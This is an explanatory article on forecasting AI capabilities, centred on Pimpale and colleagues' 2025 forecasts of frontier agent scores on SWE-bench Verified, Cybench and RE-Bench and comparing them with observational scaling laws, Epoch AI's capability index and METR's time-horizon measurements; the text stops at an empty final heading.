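# Govind Pimpale's paper on forecasting AI agents, compared with other ways of predicting AI capabilities

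## What the paper forecast and how it tested its methods

Forecasting AI capabilities means predicting how well future AI models will do at particular tasks, and by what date. These forecasts are useful to companies and governments because some of those tasks, such as breaking into computer systems, are dangerous, and safeguards take time to build. Forecasters usually work from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare models and track scores from year to year.

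*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the benchmark scores of language-model agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. An agent can, for example, run a command, read the result, edit a file and try again. The forecasts are for frontier models, meaning the best known at their date or at their level of compute, whereas earlier methods had mostly predicted the average model. Pimpale and colleagues chose the frontier because the best model at a given moment determines what people can automate, and because new risks are most likely to appear there.

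Govind Pimpale and Axel Højmark worked on the paper in the summer 2024 cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Their co-authors were Jérémy Scheurer and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The team published the paper in February 2025, along with a web summary, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025).

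### Three agent benchmarks, at two levels of effort

The forecasts cover software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. For software engineering, the team used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent must change the project's code so that it passes tests the agent never sees. Professional developers screened every task for fairness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). For cybersecurity, the team used *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 40 "Capture the Flag" challenges from four professional-level competitions. Each requires the player to exploit a weakness in a program to recover a secret string. The first human team to solve each challenge took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours. For AI research, the team used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks in machine learning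 from the evaluation group METR, on which a score of 1 equals the level of human experts.

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and prompts and runs it in a loop. Working on scaffolds, prompts and tools to get the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with the best one. A change to the scaffold can also help one model and hurt another. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a fuller terminal or web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse.

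A forecast of an agent's score therefore has to specify how much elicitation it assumes, and Pimpale and colleagues made two. For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench using a deliberately simple scaffold with a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The high-elicitation results are closer to what the best agents can do, but they come from different scaffolds, whereas only the model changes in the low-elicitation results. For RE-Bench, the team had only METR's own low-elicitation results for eight models, so they made no high-elicitation forecast.

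### Six routes from an input to a score

All six methods use either a model's release date or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, on a logarithmic scale. Release date is the simpler input. The authors had no theory of why it should predict performance, but guessed that it reflects both better algorithms and growing training budgets. They adjusted the compute figures because developers often train a small model on more data than would be optimal, since small models are cheaper to run. Such a model has used more compute than its quality suggests, so the authors replaced each raw figure with the smallest amount of compute that would, by published scaling laws, have produced an equally good model.

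Every method ends with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

A logistic curve suits benchmark scores, which tend to rise slowly while nearly all tasks are too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the maximum. If y is the score, the log-odds ln(y / (1 − y)) rise in a straight line, so the slope alone describes the pace of progress.

Two of the methods take one step. They predict the score y directly from the input x (date or log-compute):

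y = σ(ax + b)

The authors fitted a and b only on frontier models. They counted a model as frontier if no earlier model, or model with less compute, had a higher score.

The other four methods put a general measure of capability, z, between input and score:

z = cx + d, and then y = σ(ez + f)

The team tried PC-1 and the Elo rating as z. PC-1, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a single number for general capability, is the first principal component of a table of models' benchmark scores. The Elo rating is a relative score computed from people's choices between two models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For frontier models, the straight line fitted all four combinations of the two inputs and two measures well, with R² of at least 0.91.

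The two-step route looks like a richer model than the one-step route, but it has the same shape. Substituting the line into the sigmoid gives

y = σ(ecx + ed + f)

which is again a sigmoid in x, with slope ec in place of a and intercept ed + f in place of b. Going from date to Elo to score thus produces an S-curve in time, exactly as going from date to score does. What differs is how the parameters are estimated. The one-step method has to learn the pace of progress on a benchmark from the few frontier models with scores on it. In the two-step method, the line comes from the frontier models' Elo ratings and serves every benchmark alike, and the sigmoid comes from all the models with scores, weak ones included. That is a good deal more data for the same curve. In return the forecaster must assume that frontier models turn general capability into benchmark scores in the same way as everyone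 else's models do.

### What an Elo rating measures

On Chatbot Arena, which its operators renamed Arena in early 2026, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described how the site turns the votes into ratings. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, ξ:

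P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

An earlier version of the site used the Elo system from chess, and its ratings are still called Elo. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. If the top Elo rating rises in a straight line over time, each year's best model beats the previous year's best at the same rate.

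Adding the same number to every rating changes none of these probabilities, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of models that produced it. Pimpale and colleagues accept this and interpret an Elo forecast as describing how a model with that rating compares with the models of early 2025. The pool has changed since then. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models almost daily, and in May 2026 the operators began counting votes from a new kind of session and added terms to the Bradley–Terry fit to remove two biases in those votes. To check the Elo half of the forecast today, someone would first have to convert the new ratings to the old scale.

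Elo has some practical advantages. Nearly every public frontier model has a rating, the ratings are free, and they do not saturate, whereas PC-1 stops separating models once they score near the maximum on its component benchmarks. There is also some evidence that the relative judgements Elo depends on are stable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters grew harsher in absolute terms, with the share who called both answers bad rising by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, the period with most of the data, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

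Developers' behaviour is a more serious problem. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and showed in an experiment that training on such data raised a model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Rating inflation that grows over time would make the line from date to Elo too steep, and the sigmoid, fitted on older and less inflated ratings, would convert the extra points into benchmark scores that the models could not achieve. Uniform inflation would not harm the forecast, because both steps use the same ratings.

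### The backtest

To choose among the six methods, Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest, which fits a method on older models and checks its predictions on newer ones. They used 38 models that had both an Elo rating and scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models on six question-answering benchmarks covering instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the oldest group to predict the second, then on the oldest two to predict the third, and then on the oldest three to predict the last. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical size of prediction error, where 0.10 means about 10 percentage points.

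In a preliminary round, the team tested only how well each quantity predicts a benchmark score through a sigmoid, using all models and not just those at the frontier. To keep the comparison fair, they computed PC-1 without the target benchmark. PC-1 had the smallest error (0.068), followed by Elo (0.080), compute (0.102) and release date (0.146). Release date had the largest error because good and bad models appear in the same month.

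The main round tested the full routes, and only on frontier models:

| Input | Straight to score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

Here, forecasts from date do best when they go through a capability measure. Forecasting directly from date and forecasting from date through Elo produce the same kind of curve, so the drop in error from 0.125 to 0.095 must come from better estimates of the curve's parameters. But an intermediate step does not always help, since forecasting from compute through Elo gave the worst result in the table. The authors warn that frontier models are few and the errors noisy, and the small gap between 0.095 and 0.082 should not carry much weight.

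They then used the second-best route, from date to Elo to score, because release dates and Elo ratings exist for almost all frontier models. Companies no longer disclose the training compute of most of these models, and many lack the full set of benchmark scores that PC-1 requires.

It is unclear how much the backtest supports the real forecasts. The forecasts run one to three years ahead, and errors from a wrong slope grow with distance, but the backtest scored each method only on the next group of models released. The "frontier" in the test was the best of 38 openly available models, not the best models in the world. Most importantly, the test contained no agent benchmark. The approach worked tolerably for questions with short answers, but the authors then applied it to tasks where an agent may take dozens of steps and the scaffold can double the score.

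### The forecasts

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Threshold | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | low | 54% | 90% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | high | 87% | 90% | March 2026 |
| Cybench | low | 55% | 90% | June 2027 |
| Cybench | high | 66% | 90% | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | low | 0.73 | 1 (expert level) | December 2026 |

The paper is not quite consistent about its best-known pair of numbers. The abstract and the results give 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified, while the introduction has 55% and 85%. The difference is far smaller than the method's typical error. (For comparison, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the best score at 80.9% in February 2026.)

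The low-elicitation row for SWE-bench Verified shows how the curve works. The forecast rises from 54% to 90% in two years. A score of 54% is odds of 54 to 46, or log-odds of 0.16, and a score of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20. The log-odds therefore rise by about one unit a year, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by roughly 2.8. The score in January 2027 would then be about 76%. Because the pace is constant in log-odds, the score rises by 22 percentage points in the first year and only 14 in the second.

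The gap between the low-elicitation forecast of 54% and the high-elicitation forecast of 87% is 1.74 units of log-odds, or about 20 months of progress at the low-elicitation pace. A forecaster who is right about the models but misjudges how hard people will work on scaffolds can therefore be wrong by more than a year and a half. The gap is much narrower on Cybench, which Pimpale and colleagues attribute to how little work anyone had yet done on scaffolds for it.

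They also computed 95% intervals for the threshold dates by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 10,000 random samples from their data and measuring how the dates varied. With high elicitation, the interval for reaching 90% runs from October 2025 to September 2027 on SWE-bench Verified and from April 2026 to April 2029 on Cybench. The interval for RE-Bench spans almost eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033.

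All three intervals stretch much further into the future than into the past. The time to the crossing date is a distance divided by a slope, so samples with a very shallow slope put that date far in the future. The effect is largest for RE-Bench, which had data from only eight models and has a shallow curve. The team let its sigmoid level off at 1.67 instead of 1 because the benchmark's designers had estimated that the best achievable results would average 1.67. On that scale, going from 0.73 to 1 in eleven months amounts to about 0.7 units of log-odds a year, half the pace of the low-elicitation Cybench forecast. The December 2026 date for expert level is thus a midpoint that the data constrain only weakly. Even the wide intervals cover only the uncertainty from which models were in the data, and leave out the possibility that Elo doesn't keep rising linearly with date.

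The authors thought their forecasts might be too low. Nearly all their models dated from a period when progress came mainly from larger training runs. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 had introduced another way to improve performance, by letting a model spend more computation on each problem while it works, and developers were starting to train models by trial and error on agent tasks. The forecasting method accounts for neither change, and only one high-elicitation data point used o1. Apollo Research added that some of the authors considered even the high forecasts too conservative for this reason. The authors' modest effort at elicitation is another reason the forecasts might be too low, since better scaffolds than the public ones of early 2025 were surely possible.

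It is unclear whether two further limits make the forecasts too high or too low. The first is that few frontier models exist at any time, almost by definition, and splitting the estimate into two steps only partly solves this. The second is that the benchmarks cover only three fields. The paper makes no forecast for agents that browse the web or operate a desktop computer, although benchmarks for them, such as GAIA and OSWorld, already existed.

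## Predicting scores from compute and from other benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues forecast from release dates partly because companies no longer disclose training compute. Even when compute is known, it is an imperfect predictor because developers get very different amounts of capability from it. BLOOM, an open model, took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scored 31% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. Qwen-14B scored 68% with less compute, about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

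These figures come from the data that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. A scaling law relates performance to compute. Researchers normally fit one within a single model family, a set of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes. The fit is usually good, but a family seldom has more than five models, and the fitted line does not apply to other families.

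Ruan and colleagues proposed that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The relationship between a model's capability and its score on a task should then be the same whoever trained the model. If so, a researcher can fit one curve to all the public models. Ruan and colleagues called such a curve an observational scaling law because it is fitted to existing models instead of newly trained ones.

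### From known scores to unknown ones

They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 base models (models not trained to follow instructions) from 21 families. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation between models. The first component, PC-1, is roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three components together accounted for about 97%, so three numbers per model are almost enough to reconstruct its eight scores. PC-2 gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and PC-3 mainly reflects programming.

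The three numbers form a capability vector, S. For a model m in family f, with training compute C, capability follows a straight line in log-compute:

S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f

The slope θ and intercept ν differ from family to family and describe its efficiency. The score y on some other task then follows a sigmoid:

y_m ≈ σ(β · S_m + α)

Here β and α are the same for every family. Substituting the first equation into the second gives an ordinary scaling law for one family. The linear fit is good for PC-1, with R² above 0.9 within each family that had comparable compute figures. It is weaker for the other two components.

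Predicting a score requires only the second equation, because S is calculated directly from a model's known benchmark results. The method therefore works for models such as GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not disclosed. Ruan and colleagues reintroduced compute only as a unit of measurement, converting each model's capability into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

### How the predictions held up

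For their main test, they fitted the curve on 47 weaker models, none with more training compute than Llama-2-7B, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They chose tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because performance seemed to jump suddenly at a certain size, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian. With dozens of models instead of five, the jumps turned out to be steep but smooth sigmoids. The weak models were enough to predict where the rise would come, and the errors were much smaller than those of a fit on compute. (For arithmetic tasks the researchers had to lower the compute cutoff to a quarter, because too many of the "weak" models were already near perfect.)

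They had seen all 77 models when they designed the method, so they also registered their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves for the emergent tasks remained accurate. On a set of school mathematics problems with plain prompting, the predictions were somewhat inaccurate, though still better than predictions based on compute.

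The method can miss skills that the input benchmarks do not cover. Ruan and colleagues suggest this is why their curve did not quite match the results for transliteration into the phonetic alphabet. They also do not adjust for benchmark questions leaking into training data. Such leaks would inflate a model's apparent capability and make the prediction for an unleaked task too high.

The test on agents is the most relevant one here, but it is very small. Ruan and colleagues used two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top tenth of the models on each, which left GPT-4 and Claude 2 to predict on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, even though the models used for fitting scored more than 10% lower. But results for two general-purpose chat models from 2023 cannot show whether the method would work for models trained specifically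 to act as agents.

Programming ability had a large weight in both agent fits, and two or three components predicted agent scores better than one. Pimpale and colleagues used only PC-1 in their backtest, which left out the component that mainly reflects programming. For the real forecasts they used Elo, which is also a single number.

Ruan and colleagues also answer a different question from Pimpale and colleagues. They use a model's known scores on standard benchmarks to predict how well it will do on another task, without using dates. Pimpale and colleagues predict when the frontier will reach a given score, so they must first forecast capability. The success with GPT-4 therefore supports only the step from capability to score, and leaves open whether capability will keep rising at the forecast rate.

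*Sloth* (2024) extends the approach to models that nobody has trained yet. It predicts scores from a model's parameter count and the size of its training set, using a few latent skills that all model families and benchmarks share. A developer could use it to estimate what a larger model in a family would score. Predicting the date of that score would still require a forecast of when someone will build the model.

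### What compute predicts on its own

Some researchers have fitted scores to compute across model families, despite the differences in efficiency. Ruan and colleagues say a 2024 study by David Owen did this with public models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did the same for GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. Most models below 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing, and beyond that point every tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, but the trend was much noisier.

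Compute and scores are only loosely related, even on GPQA. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) gives an R² of 0.45, so compute accounts for less than half of the variation in scores. DeepSeek-V2, trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 42%, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 20 times as much compute.

DeepSeek-V2 came out eleven months after that version of GPT-4, and the delay matters because scores have risen faster over time than compute growth alone would explain. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At 12 points per tenfold increase, that would raise GPQA scores by 7 or 8 points a year. But Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58% in October 2024. That is a rise of 23 points in fifteen months, more than twice the increase expected from compute growth alone.

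### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

In *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI argues that growing compute drives AI progress, but its benchmark projections don't use compute as an input. The researchers kept only the scores that were plausibly the best when published, rescaled them so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1, and fitted a sigmoid to them over time. This method predicts scores directly from dates, an approach that had the largest error of the three date-based methods in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest.

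When the best score on SWE-bench Verified was around 70%, Epoch AI projected that models would solve the benchmark in 2026. This agrees closely with Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecast, in which the best score reaches 90% in March 2026. The high-elicitation forecast is the natural comparison because Epoch AI included results that developers had reported from private set-ups.

Epoch AI projected that RE-Bench would be solved in 2027. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents would reach a score of 1, the expert level, in December 2026, but Epoch AI's target is harder because it set the maximum score at 1.5. If "solved" means 90% of that maximum, or 1.35, Pimpale and colleagues' curve would reach it only around the middle of 2028, so Epoch AI's forecast is faster. Epoch AI had seven more months of data, and Pimpale and colleagues had only low-elicitation results for this benchmark.

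The approach works only on benchmarks where models have already begun to improve. While every model scores near zero, the data contain almost no information about when scores will start to rise or how steeply. Epoch AI adds 90% prediction bands to its curves and warns that the real uncertainty is greater.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark gives a short record, since it separates models only while their scores are well away from both ends. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks together to get a longer one. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gave every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and modelled the score as

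score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means the tasks are similarly difficult, so a small increase in capability takes models from failing most of them to solving most of them.

The team fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but they overlap enough to compare models that have no benchmark in common. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the team set them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

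The formula is the sigmoid that Pimpale and colleagues used to convert Elo to a score, but with a different measure of capability. This measure doesn't need votes from users. It also doesn't use dates, so the fit doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time. When Ho and colleagues plotted the frontier models by release date, they found a roughly straight line with a slope of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line gives a capability of around 4.4 in October 2028.

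Each year, the log-odds of the frontier score on a benchmark rise by the annual gain, 0.55, times the benchmark's slope. The frontier score would take two years to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 4, and four years on one with a slope of 2.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain comes from compute. They measured how capability rises with compute within three Llama families, where the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed constant, so a forecast based on compute alone would miss roughly half of the progress. This is equivalent to the compute needed to reach a given capability falling about sixfold a year, though estimates from the three families range from no fall at all to a fiftyfold one.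 The central estimate fits Pimpale and colleagues' guess that release date captures better algorithms as well as bigger budgets.

The trend may have steepened in spring 2024. When Ho and colleagues allowed one bend in the line, the best fit placed it then, with the pace rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models such as o1. But the evidence for the bend is not strong. The speed-up of 1.95 times was just below the team's threshold of a doubling, and the same procedure falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

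Few models do well on a hard new benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat lower part of the sigmoid. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Forecasts based on these estimates would therefore put the date when models solve the benchmarks too late.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The frontier's growth of 0.55 units a year on the original scale equals roughly 13 to 16 ECI points a year, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor.

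The index has grown well beyond the original data. The version of Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* from before the latest change of method lists 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench but not RE-Bench. METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task models can complete, are now an input too, so agreement between the two measures is no longer independent evidence. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI value, and Epoch AI uses its best result on each. Every new fit can slightly shift the values of old models, so checking an ECI forecast means comparing it with the outcome on the same version of the scale, much as with Elo.

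In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry moved the index to a Bayesian model to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. Ho and colleagues had drawn their error bars by shifting one AI model's capability until the fit became 5% worse. This shows how tightly the data constrain that capability estimate, but it doesn't give a probability. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to a range of plausible values, which can be used to calculate how likely it is that one AI model is really more capable than another.

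### What a single number hides

A common objection to all these scales is that one number cannot express models' different strengths. Ho and colleagues' results support this objection. On SWE-bench Verified, their formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which requires models to work with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard these results as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for image tasks. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham, who ran a principal component analysis on nearly the same data and found a second component alongside general capability. Burnham named it "Claudiness", and models that score high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

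Ho and colleagues accept that a single number cannot be strictly right. They chose it because it was the simplest version of the idea to try, and they say it still predicts most benchmarks well. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

That supports using the index to track long-run progress, but it is weaker support for using it to forecast the best score on one benchmark. Much of the R² comes from telling weak models from strong ones, which is easy when the data span several years. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress, so a specialism can decide which model leads. The top score on a coding benchmark will tend to come from a model that is unusually good at coding for its general capability. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the step from Elo to score on all models, so their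 method cannot account for this. If developers put a growing share of their effort into coding agents, its forecasts will be too low.

Ho and colleagues suggest checking for this problem before using their scale to forecast a single benchmark, and say that it may sometimes be better to extrapolate the benchmark's own scores. That again leaves the forecaster with only a handful of data points. Epoch AI now offers separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are broader than a single benchmark but narrower than the general index. They use the same scale as the general index, so a score of 160 in mathematics can be compared with a score of 155 overall. A model needs at least two benchmark scores between 5% and 95% in a field to get a score on that field's index. The mathematics and software indices use only some of the general index's benchmarks, so they are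 based on less data, and some models with a general score have no score in these fields.

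## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

In March 2025, a month after Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts, METR proposed measuring AI progress by the time a task takes a skilled person. This unit is familiar, whereas an ECI score of 155 or an Elo rating has meaning only within its own scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

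### From human times to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks that take between 1 minute and 30 hours. One of these, which takes about an hour, was to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The other seven were the RE-Bench research tasks, each rated at eight hours.

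Professionals with an average of about five years' experience spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable human times for them.

They then ran 12 frontier models and four near-frontier ones, from GPT-2 (2019) to o3 (2025), about eight times on each task. Every run counted as a success or a failure, with the bar set at human performance. For each model they fitted a logistic curve:

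P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks.

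In the notes to its regularly updated chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can work for two hours, though people often read it that way. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

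Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a roughly straight line. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3. It had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon had doubled at almost the same rate. At this rate, the four doublings from one hour to sixteen take about 28 months. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a central estimate of mid-2029. They noted that o3 lay above the line, and that if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date could move to 2027 or even late 2026.

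Failed runs gave some idea of what had improved. Of GPT-4's 31 failures, 12 involved repeating an action that had not worked, compared with 2 of o1's 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

### Horizons compared with benchmark scores

METR's method has nearly the same structure as Pimpale and colleagues' two-step route, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of the Elo rating. A straight line relates the release date to the log horizon, and a sigmoid relates the log horizon to the chance of success. The formula also resembles the one behind Epoch AI's capability scale, which subtracts a benchmark's difficulty from a model's capability. But Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures it by timing people on the tasks, so the horizon can be expressed as an amount of human working time.

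Unlike a benchmark score, a horizon has no maximum and can keep doubling as long as there are tasks long enough to measure it. Those tasks are expensive, because timing the longest ones means paying several experts to spend days on each. Pimpale and colleagues needed no human timings and could use METR's RE-Bench scores unchanged. Their forecast of the average RE-Bench score also reflects partial progress, whereas METR's horizon calculation counts an agent that gets most of the way to the human result on an eight-hour task as having failed.

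### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161), compared with every 165 days on the old one. At the new rate, the horizon would grow from one hour to sixteen in about 17 months, compared with 28 months if it doubled every seven months.

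| Model | Release | 50% horizon in Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

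Part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the rest.

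METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new task set as nearly saturated too. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on evidence from Anthropic, but thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 had sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it had chosen poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

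In METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

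### Do other measures agree?

Epoch AI's capability scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. SWE-bench Verified alone predicts it less accurately than guessing the average for every model, which supports Epoch AI's decision to combine many benchmarks. The R² is less impressive than it looks, though, because both the capability scale and the time horizon rise with release date, and any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will correlate.

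Epoch AI's index rises by 13 to 16 points a year. That growth is equivalent to time horizons doubling about every four months, close to METR's figure of 131 days, so one doubling corresponds to roughly five points on the index.

Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts imply a pace similar to METR's. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, each doubling adds about 0.6 to the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length. The log-odds then rise by about 1.05 a year at METR's original rate and 1.7 at the newer one. In the low-elicitation forecasts, they rise by about 1 a year on SWE-bench Verified and 1.4 on Cybench. The comparison is rough because a benchmark mixes tasks of many lengths, but three approaches with different inputs give rates of the same order of magnitude.

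Estimates of time horizons agree much less on their length than on how fast they grow. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and horizons calculated from it have doubled about every five months, but in early 2026 they were almost four times as long as METR's. A factor of four is two doublings, so the forecast date for "AI reaches a 40-hour horizon" can move by nine or ten months depending on which tasks the forecaster means. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to examine other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

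Even the growth rate depends on how researchers obtain the times people take to complete the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on the researchers' own tasks. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too short for the easiest tasks, which would have made the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

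### How forecasts from the trend have fared

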